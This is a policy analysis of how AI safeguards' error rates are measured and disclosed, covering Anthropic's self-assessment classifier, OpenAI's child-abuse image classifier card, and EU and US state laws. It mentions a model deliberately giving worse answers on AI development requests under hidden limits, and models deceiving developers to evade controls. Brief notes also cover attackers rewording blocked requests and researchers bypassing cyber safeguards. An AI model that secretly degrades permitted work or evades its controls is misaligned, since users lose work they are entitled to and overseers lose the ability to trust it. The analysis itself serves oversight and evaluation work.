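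Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to block requests. When researchers tried this, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learn from a block which wording to change. Anthropic gave the same reason for hiding its limits on AI development. Unlike those limits, self-assessment doesn't change the answer, so a user who is flagged by mistake loses some privacy but doesn't spend a day debugging.

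### Agreement with a stronger classifier

The 78% measures agreement with a stronger AI model, which Zhang and colleagues prompted to act as a classifier and whose labels they treated as correct. This is a reasonable way to grade far more conversations than people could read, but the stronger model makes mistakes too.

Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 800 are truly harmful, and misses another 200 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 flagged conversations. In the worst case, those 780 include all 200 harmless conversations, and self-assessment also misses the 200 harmful ones that the stronger classifier missed. It then catches 580 of the 1,000 truly harmful conversations. In the best case, all 780 are harmful and self-assessment also catches the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, for a total of 980. True recall could be anywhere from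 58% to 98%, and the published figure would be 78% in either case.

The best case is plausible. Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. If self-assessment flagged a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the flag would count as a false positive in this test.

The worst case is also plausible, because similar models may make similar mistakes. Anthropic trained Claude to imitate assessments by Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. If the reference classifier uses the same model or a close relative, Claude may have learned to make the same mistakes, and these would count as successes in the agreement rate. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) raises the related worry that a prompt that has manipulated Claude into answering may also affect its judgement of the conversation.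 A separate classifier is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model.

Human reviewers could check precision by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. Recall is much harder to check because the missed cases are scattered among a huge number of harmless conversations.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if the stronger classifier were always right, most of the conversations that self-assessment flags could be harmless. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful. In a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 (1%) of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 7% of these 10,770 flags would be correct.

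In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a harmful share p:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The harmful share, known as the base rate or prevalence, has a huge effect on precision:

| Harmful share | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Precision | Share of conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% | 1.8% |
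| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Precision falls by a factor of nine between the last two rows, but the share of conversations flagged hardly changes, so an operator who tracks only the number of flags would barely notice the drop.

If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, catching every harmful one would raise precision only from 7% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while keeping recall at 78% would raise precision to 44%.

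A precision of 7% would be far too low for a control that blocks people, but it can be acceptable for a list that humans review. Reading 10,770 conversations at two minutes each would take about 359 hours, so it helps to decide which to read first. 凤凰网 reported that each night Anthropic groups flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team.

False flags probably cluster in certain accounts, which would make grouping less effective. If they were scattered at random, an account with 100 harmless conversations in a day would get five or more false flags only about once in 300 days. But a toxicology lab has similar conversations every day, so a classifier that wrongly flags one may wrongly flag dozens. A developer should therefore also report how false flags are distributed across accounts.

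The harmful share also varies between accounts. Self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Nearly every flag on an account like that could be correct, even if most flags on other accounts are wrong.

### Three rates that readers confuse

The example with 1 harmful conversation in 1,000 gives three very different percentages for the same classifier:

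| Rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share affected | Flagged conversations, out of all conversations | 10,770 of 1,000,000, or 1.1% |
| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged, out of all harmless conversations | 9,990 of 999,000, or 1% |
| Precision | Harmful conversations flagged, out of all flagged conversations | 780 of 10,770, or 7% |

It's tempting to read a 1% false-positive rate as meaning that 99% of flags are correct. In this example, 93% of them are wrong.

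Fable 5's "less than 5% of sessions" is the share of all sessions that had a fallback. This includes every wrongly flagged session, so if nearly all sessions are harmless, the false-positive rate can be no more than about 5%. Precision can't be calculated from this figure, because the fallbacks could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

Fable 5's 5% rate is per session and Sonnet 4.5's 0.05% rate is per query, so comparing them directly would exaggerate the difference, even before allowing for the wider range of topics that Fable 5's classifiers cover. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, a 5% rate per session would mean only about 0.26% per request.

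A label must also describe the test population, as an earlier Anthropic classifier shows. In preliminary tests on synthetic conversations, the classifier detected 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries with no false positives, and 96.2% of its verdicts were correct overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful, since the 5.2% of harmful conversations it missed made up 3.8% of the whole test. The harmful share of real traffic is far smaller. If the test had included 100 harmless conversations, the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 3%. At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, precision would be about 3%, compared with 100% in the test.

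Error rates also apply only to traffic that the classifiers screen. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons classifiers didn't run on conversations from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access. An internal setting had switched off blocking and logging, so the classifiers' recall on those 133 million exchanges was zero.

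## OpenAI's model card for its child abuse image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*, which puts the evidence on a single classifier in one document, whereas Anthropic's error rates are spread across launch posts, system cards and papers. The classifier estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The card's detection rates by race suggest that the classifier misses a much larger share of abuse images of Black children than of other children.

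### What the classifier does and who can use it

Companies look for abuse images in two main ways. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of images that reviewers have already confirmed as abuse, so it can't find new material, including newly made AI images. Classifiers analyze the picture itself, which allows them to detect images that no one has reviewed.

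OpenAI's classifier returns two signals. The main one indicates whether an image may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and the second indicates whether that material may be AI-generated. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI describes the classifier as the first broadly available one with the second signal.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit to which companies report child abuse material, helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues say the partnership gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. Few companies could assemble such data themselves, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries.

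The classifier is free, but organisations have to apply. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an applicant must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST develops free safety software, and its review tool, Coop, supported the classifier from launch.

### What the card covers

The card starts with the classifier's design, training data and definitions. It then moves on to tests, the choice of launch version, advice on use, and known limitations. It has something for nearly every field of a drug-style label:

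| Field | In the card |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Intended uses, definitions, and how to fit the classifier into a child safety system |
| Range | Trade-offs between precision and recall, and how OpenAI selected the launch version |
| Failure threshold | Weaker detection for the youngest children and some demographic groups, with video listed as untested |
| Side effects | Precision, and why it changes on real traffic |
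| Affected groups | Results by estimated age, race and sex |
| Revision history | Only a publication date, since this is the first version |

Listing video as untested is good practice, because a deployer might otherwise assume that results for still images apply to it.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit the card with "substantial detail on precision and recall trade-offs". This implies that the card reports results at more than one threshold, since a trade-off isn't visible at just one. But they and Newsroom America quote figures without stating the thresholds. A deployer should find the threshold for each figure before relying on it.

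OpenAI tested the classifier offline and online. An offline test uses a fixed set of images with known labels, so it can measure recall. An online test uses real uploads, which give a better idea of the reviewers' workload, but nobody knows how many abuse images the classifier missed. Precision is usually lower online, where abuse images are much rarer.

OpenAI's general guidance for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends combining hash matching, classifiers and text signals, depending on the service, and having people review high-confidence or severe cases. Human review matters because a mistake could cause an innocent user to lose their account or be reported to the authorities.

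A threshold may also need to change over time. OpenAI warns in the documentation for its general moderation service that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies based on scores may need recalibration. The child abuse classifier's name in the software, "omni-moderation-csam-latest", suggests that OpenAI could upgrade it in the same way, which would make the card's figures out of date.

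### Half as many flags for the same number of finds

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags makes each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be correct.

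The comparison doesn't reveal how often either tool is right. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images:

| | Old tool | New classifier | Wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 10% of the old flags were correct | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 520, or 19% | Fall from 900 to 420 |
| If 40% of the old flags were correct | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 520, or 77% | Fall from 600 to 120 |

Both rows fit OpenAI's result, but the first describes a tool that is usually wrong and the second one that is usually right.

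The comparison does not give recall either. If the new classifier found 100 abusive images, the uploads could have contained 110 or 400. The two tools might also have found different images, in which case running both would catch more than either alone.

A developer with a better classifier can use the improvement to reduce wrongful flags, find more abuse, or do both. In this comparison, nearly all of the improvement went toward reducing flags. At a lower threshold, the new classifier could probably have flagged as many images as the old tool and found more abuse. A platform with plenty of reviewers might prefer that, which is a good reason to publish results at several thresholds.

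Newsroom America's account also doesn't name the existing tool used for comparison. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes the company's use of a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit. If that was the tool, the comparison would interest the many platforms that use Thorn's products.

### Three results from early partners

Three companies tried the classifier before launch. Newsroom America gives one result from each:

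| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision, for the highest-scoring flags only |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall, for one kind of material |

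It would be a mistake to rank or average these results, because one classifier could produce all three on the same day. Suppose it flags 1,000 cases, 200 of them with high confidence. Reviewers confirm 144 of those 200 (72%), and the company bans users in 250 of the 1,000 (one in four). The day's uploads also include 100 sexualised drawings, and the classifier flags 90 of them.

The ban rate is the hardest to interpret. A correct flag might not lead to a ban because the user has already left, or a flag might lead to a ban for a different violation that a reviewer noticed. A stricter company would also report a higher rate with the same classifier. SafetyKit's 90% comes without a false-positive rate, and a classifier that flagged every drawing would score 100%.

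The 72% precision figure is the most useful of the three for planning, since a company can use it to estimate how many images its reviewers would see. They would look at about 139 images for every 100 they confirm, compared with 500 at 20% precision. But a platform that also reviews lower-scoring flags should expect precision below 72%, and its traffic may be very different from fal's.

### Detection rates by race

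According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed abuse images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often as those tagged as other groups.

An overall recall figure could easily have hidden this gap. Suppose a test set has 1,000 abuse images, 100 of them tagged as Black, and the classifier detects 61 of those 100 and 792 (88%) of the other 900. Overall recall is then 85%, which looks normal beside the figures for the other groups. Even if the classifier missed every image tagged as Black, overall recall would still be 79%.

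The gap's reliability depends partly on the number of images in each group, which Rodriguez and colleagues don't give. A rate of 61.3% requires at least 31 images, with 19 detected. With only 31 images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 78%, which is still below the lowest figure for the other groups. The uncertainty would be greater if many images came from the same few cases, and the other groups' rates also have margins of error. Chance alone still seems unlikely to explain the gap.

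The cause is unclear. The classifier may have had too few training images of Black children, or the images in that group may differ in quality or content. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags can't show whether skin tone is responsible. OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data, so it may find the problem hard to fix alone. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, may have different gaps.

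### What a deployer can do about the gap

A deployer could lower the threshold for every image, but this would wrongly flag more images. Whether it narrowed the gap would depend on how the missed images scored. A small reduction would catch many more of the images tagged as Black if most of those missed scored just below the threshold, but almost none if they scored near zero. Recall by group at several thresholds would show whether the gap narrows.

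Lowering the threshold only for images of Black children is much less practical. Software would have to guess the race of everyone in every uploaded image, and its mistakes would add to the classifier's own.

Hash matching can fill part of the gap because it doesn't depend on how a child looks, but it works only on images that someone has already found and confirmed. The lists of known images may also underrepresent Black children if earlier tools missed more images of them. A second classifier might not help. Rodriguez and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar biases in competing products, and nobody can check because the developers of those products don't publish model cards.

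Reviewers can also give a low score less weight as evidence of innocence when the images show Black children. If a user reports an account with such images and the classifier finds nothing, reviewers should look at the images themselves before closing the case.

The unequal detection rates would also distort statistics about victims. If Black children appear in 10% of the abuse images on a platform and the classifier detects 88% of the other images, they will appear in about 7% of the images it detects. An official who used the detected images to decide which victims need support would underestimate the share who are Black.

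None of this would be possible with only an overall recall figure. Results by group change what a competent safety team would do in its everyday work, so they are useful to more than just researchers who study bias.

### The case for publishing

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that performance figures guide "everything from where to set detection thresholds to when to bring in human review". They also expect published figures to help developers see what to improve, funders see where research is needed, and the field agree on standard measures. As a precedent, they cite research on other kinds of image recognition in which greater transparency led to less racial bias.

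François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) made the case for model cards in April, before OpenAI's card existed. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, they wrote that organisations routinely give up on child safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them. Some classifiers learn from confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The two kinds miss different images, but an engineer choosing between products usually can't tell which kind each one is.

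This is good evidence that deployers want the figures, but it comes from the writers' own experience rather than a study of platforms before and after publication. The card is also too new for anyone to know whether it has improved detection.

The praise for the card comes partly from people with a stake in it. Camille François, ROOST's founding president, and Margaret Mitchell, who first proposed model cards, are co-authors of both articles. But in their November article they also highlight the card's most damaging number and insist that OpenAI investigate the cause and demonstrate improvement.

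### Why developers keep quiet

Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism, or even liability, as a major obstacle to publication. A newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer can quote the 61.3% against OpenAI, but has nothing to quote against a competitor that publishes no figures, even if the competitor's classifier is worse.

Drug companies have the opposite incentive, because they can lose a lawsuit for failing to warn about a hazard, and disclosure offers them some protection. Without a similar duty to warn, a classifier's developer may reasonably conclude that it is safer not to disclose. Deployers could have the same worry, because a platform that read about the gap and did nothing may find its inaction harder to defend than one that didn't know.

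François and colleagues call a related problem a "tragedy of first movers". The first company to publish imperfect results has no competitors' results to compare them with, so every company waits. Customers could normally break the deadlock by refusing to buy undocumented products, but they have little leverage here because fewer than five commercial classifiers can detect new abuse material and switching between them is expensive.

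Now that OpenAI has published its model card, other developers should find it easier to publish theirs. A competitor that detects 75% of abuse images tagged as Black would have looked bad in October, but could now present that figure as better than OpenAI's, provided the test sets were comparable. ROOST is adding some pressure through Coop, which shows customers a model card for every outside tool it supports and leaves the fields empty if the developer supplies no information.

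Rodriguez and colleagues answer the fear of criticism by arguing that hiding risks doesn't make them go away. The risks to children do remain when a company hides them, but a company that discloses them still faces legal exposure. A law requiring every developer to publish the same types of figures would do more, because companies that disclose risks honestly would no longer stand out.

### Whether the figures help offenders

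François and colleagues also address the objection that publishing a system's weaknesses helps offenders evade detection. They reply that hiding weaknesses protects a system poorly because adversaries find them anyway. They say platforms should instead use several layers of protection, so that getting past one isn't enough.

Publishing some details would help offenders, but this objection is weaker here than for Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development. A lab can reword a request thousands of times at little risk, whereas someone who uploads illegal images to test a classifier may be reported to the authorities after the first attempt. Only approved organisations can query OpenAI's classifier directly. Overall error rates and results by group therefore seem safe to publish, but it would be better to share a detailed list of the kinds of image that score low only with approved users.

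### Who can check the figures

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's offline test, because it would be illegal to give them the images. OpenAI noted in 2025 that US law also bars developers from testing AI models with this material, even if it is simulated, and that this makes safeguards harder to validate. It supported a New York bill to protect responsible detection and reporting work, but from OpenAI's description, it isn't clear that the bill would protect a company that publishes poor results.

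A deployer can measure the classifier's precision on its own platform by having reviewers check the images it flags. It can also run a collection of lawful images, such as family beach photos, to see how many the classifier wrongly flags. But it can't measure recall by running confirmed abuse images and counting how many the classifier catches, because OpenAI tells developers never to submit known abuse material. Deployers therefore have to trust OpenAI's recall figures, the part of the card they are least able to replace with their own tests.

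François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the UK's Internet Watch Foundation keep a verified test set on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and get back results by type of material and demographic group, without seeing the images. Every classifier would be tested on the same images, so a customer could compare OpenAI's 61.3% with a competitor's figure. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarking, and ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of detection tools. The body running the server would still have to decide which images to include and how to label them. If its collection came mostly from cases that earlier classifiers had found, the test would make all of them look better than they are.

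## What AI laws require developers to disclose about safeguards

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish the operating range of a runtime safety control. The closest requirement is Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires developers to disclose accuracy figures and known weaknesses. But it covers only AI systems with certain sensitive uses and won't apply until December 2027. The rules that already cover companies like Anthropic and OpenAI require them to explain how they manage the most serious risks, but mostly let them choose which numbers to include.

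### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of what people use it for. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices can also count. The company that supplies a high-risk system, called its provider, must give "instructions for use" to the organisations that deploy it. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, touches on all six fields of the drug-style checklist:

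| Field | What the instructions must contain | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The system's intended purpose | Nothing important |
| Range | The tested level of accuracy, "including its metrics" | The settings of any control inside the system |
| Failure threshold | "Known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy or robustness | The point at which performance becomes unacceptable |
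| Side effects | Foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Other unwanted changes, such as more flattery |
| Affected groups | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Any group the provider considers irrelevant |
| Revision history | Changes planned when the system was first assessed | A log of later, unplanned changes |

Article 13 requires something like an error rate, and it partly requires a failure threshold and a side-effect report. It doesn't require a numerical range for an individual control, because the figures it requires describe the whole system.

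Suppose a company sells a hiring tool built on Llama-3.1-8B and steers it at −4, the strength Bonás and colleagues chose for that model. In their tests, steering vectors built from other languages barely reduced unsafe calls on Hindi prompts. If the tool had the same weakness, its instructions would probably have to mention it, since it is a known circumstance that affects robustness. It is unclear whether the instructions would also have to give the steering strength, or even mention that the tool uses steering.

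Leaving out the control's strength may not matter much if the deployer can't change it. For example, an employer using a hiring tool it can't adjust mostly needs to know how often the tool goes wrong, and for whom. An employer that can adjust the strength also needs to know the safe range, just as a doctor setting a dose needs a dose range. Article 13 would serve that employer better if it explicitly required this disclosure.

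Few of the controls in the earlier cases would need these instructions. A general-purpose model like Claude Fable 5 isn't high-risk in itself, and OpenAI's child abuse image classifier is used for content moderation, which isn't one of the listed uses. A company that built a high-risk product on Fable 5 would have to write instructions for that product.

The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. When the Commission proposed the delay, it tied the timing to whether technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The law lets providers choose their own accuracy metrics, but it was still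 hard to apply without an agreed way to measure compliance.

### What developers of general-purpose models must document

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document certain information for the authorities or for "downstream" companies that build products on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Of these items, only the summary is available to everyone, and it does not cover safeguards.

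The downstream documentation could be more useful to deployers, because Article 53 requires it to give companies that build on a model a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development requests made some answers worse by design, which is a limitation in the ordinary sense. A European company building a machine-learning product on Fable 5 could therefore reasonably argue that Anthropic had to explain them, but Article 53 doesn't specify how precise that explanation must be.

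Providers of the most advanced models have more duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", such as loss of human control or help with making biological weapons. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, and their technical documentation must include evaluation results and the metrics used. Authorities can request this documentation, but the public can't.

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign to help show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to sending the Commission's AI Office a Model Report when they release a model with systemic risk. The report describes the safety mitigations and their limitations, explains why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable, and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions are the closest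 thing to a failure threshold in the rules for general-purpose models. For example, a signatory might write that its case for release fails if someone finds a universal jailbreak for its biology classifier.

The Code doesn't require a set error rate or dose–response curve for each control. A signatory has to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code names the stages of development at which providers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a provider can comply while disclosing little.

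### What the Commission can demand

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't investigate or fine anyone for breaking them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has had three main powers since 2 August 2026.

Article 91, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider has drawn up and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The Commission could therefore ask for a runtime classifier's recall at several thresholds, even if the provider had never documented those figures. Article 92 lets the Commission access a model and evaluate it directly.

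Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to add mitigations if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

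With these powers, the Commission could get far more detail from a developer than under any of the publication duties, but only if it knows what to ask. The AI Office has opened one channel for downstream companies to report model providers and another for whistleblowers, so a deployer that suspects an undocumented control can report it. Staffing may be a bigger problem. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

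Articles 91 to 93 also don't require the Commission to publish what it learns, so a hospital choosing between two models could benefit from the Commission's pressure on both providers without seeing the error rates.

### Published frameworks in three US states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three impose their most extensive duties on a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

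*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires large frontier developers in California to publish a "frontier AI framework", their standing policy for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. The framework must cover how the developer applies mitigations and how it uses outsiders to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks". The transparency report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results, and list the model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses".

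The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, has slightly stronger wording than California's law. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A regulator could argue that a detailed account of a classifier includes its error rates, but the Act doesn't define "detail". The Act's section on rulemaking may let the state settle the question without new legislation.

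The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has content rules close to California's, but it also requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". A researcher could then collect every developer's summaries automatically. Comparing them would still be difficult because the Act does not set common fields. One developer could report recall at a 1% false-positive rate, while another could report the number of hours testers spent attacking its model.

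None of the three laws requires developers to report a numerical range, error rate, failure threshold or side effects for a safeguard. All three do require developers to explain their "thresholds", but these are the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, not the scores at which a classifier blocks a request.

California's SB 53 makes reporting mandatory but "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers shortly before the final vote. The bill therefore does little to standardise reporting, although the legislature found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

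### Safeguards outside the state laws

The framework and the risk summaries cover only catastrophic risks. All three states define these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

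This definition treats the controls in the earlier cases very differently:

- Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons classifiers are clearly relevant, since they exist to prevent expert-level help with weapons.
- Its cyber classifiers are only partly relevant. A hacker who closely directs a model's attack is providing human oversight, so that kind of misuse seems to fall outside the definition.
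- OpenAI's child abuse image classifier is outside it. No state law of this type required OpenAI to publish the 61.3% detection rate for images tagged as Black, or any other figure on the card.
- Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development are probably outside it too, but the separate duty to list restrictions on use might have covered them.

California's duty to list restrictions was already in force when Anthropic launched Fable 5. If that duty covered the hidden limits, the paragraph in the 319-page system card probably satisfied it, because developers can put the required information in a larger document such as a system card. Developers must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", but the law doesn't clearly require each restriction in it to be easy to find.

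The laws also require little disclosure when a developer changes a control after launch. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, and its own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. In Anthropic's own testing, an August 2026 change to its biology classifier cut fallbacks by about 85%, but because the classifier is separate from the model, a developer could reasonably conclude that such a change doesn't modify the model. Drug companies must update a label when new information makes it inaccurate, and a similar rule for safeguards would cover the changes that users notice most.

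### What only the authorities see

In California, New York and Illinois, large developers must send the government summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries and reports of "critical safety incidents" are exempt from public records requests. Incident reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

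A safeguard can fail without the failure counting as a critical safety incident. The definition covers certain harms that have already happened, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, and that discovery alone would have met neither condition. The California committee's analysis lists this focus on actual harm among the changes lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents. Because of this focus, the state may not learn of a safeguard's failure threshold until someone has crossed it and caused a disaster.

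Developers can also redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule would also be sensible for publishing operating ranges. A developer could redact the input length at which a biology classifier starts to fail, and readers would still know that the weakness exists. Hiding the false-positive rate on harmless biology questions would be much harder to justify, because knowing it barely helps an attacker.

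The redaction rule has less effect in practice than it could, because developers rarely need to redact numbers that the law doesn't require them to record.

### Illinois's independent audits

From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers covered by the Illinois Act must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result.

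In Illinois, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states that guarantees an outside reader for the redacted parts. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking or copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general can request the report, but the developer can redact their copy too.

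The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks, reports and related duties, but doesn't directly test whether a classifier works. The auditor must assess the developer's "internal controls", but this means management arrangements, such as which senior staff are responsible for compliance.

Suppose a developer's transparency report summarises a test in which its biology classifier caught 96% of harmful requests. An auditor could check that the test happened, that the result was 96% and that the developer hadn't left out a worse result from the same assessment. If the developer had written only that the classifier "performed well", the auditor would have much less to check. The audits will therefore be most useful when developers voluntarily publish specific figures.

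### The duties compared

The table gives the main duties that bear on safeguards:

| Law | Content | Recipient | Trigger for updates | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Accuracy, known weaknesses and foreseeable risks | Deployers | None in Article 13, but the instructions must be correct | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Capabilities and limitations, plus evaluation results and mitigations for models with systemic risk | Authorities and companies building on the model | Provider must keep documentation current | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and possible recall |
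| California SB 53 | Framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each model | Public, with incidents and internal-use risks reported to the state | New or substantially modified model, and a yearly framework review | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, but with the framework "in detail" | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
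| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in California, with machine-readable summaries and an audit report | As in California, with a redacted audit report for the public | As in California, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a 3% fine is €300 million, while the maximum penalty for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. California's bill originally had a $10 million maximum, which lawmakers reduced when they removed a plan for independent audits from 2030. Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties, as GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) records for California, and the New York and Illinois Acts also give private individuals no right to sue. A startup that loses a week to an undocumented control therefore can't sue the developer under these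 Acts, whereas a patient injured by a drug can sue the manufacturer over an inadequate warning.

### Promises and measurements

All three state laws penalise a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This makes a framework enforceable, but it also discourages developers from putting numbers in it. Suppose one developer writes that its biology classifier will always catch at least 95% of harmful requests in a fixed test, while a rival writes only that it uses "robust classifiers". If an update lowers both classifiers to 93%, the first developer has broken its framework and may owe $1 million, while the rival has complied with its own despite having an equally weak classifier.

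A developer can mostly avoid this problem by publishing a measurement in the transparency report instead of a promise in the framework. "The classifier caught 95% of harmful requests in our May test" remains true even if the classifier later gets worse. The developer still can't make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. An honest measurement later found to be wrong should qualify for this exemption.

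The rule against misleading statements gives readers more reason to trust voluntary figures on catastrophic risks. It doesn't cover unpublished figures or most claims about other kinds of safeguards, such as child safety classifiers.

### Voluntary reporting standards

Voluntary standards could fill some of these gaps, but the main ones aren't designed to describe individual controls. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the indicators and the group of companies between those editions, so the drop doesn't mean that every company became more secretive, but it makes it hard to argue that voluntary transparency is steadily improving.

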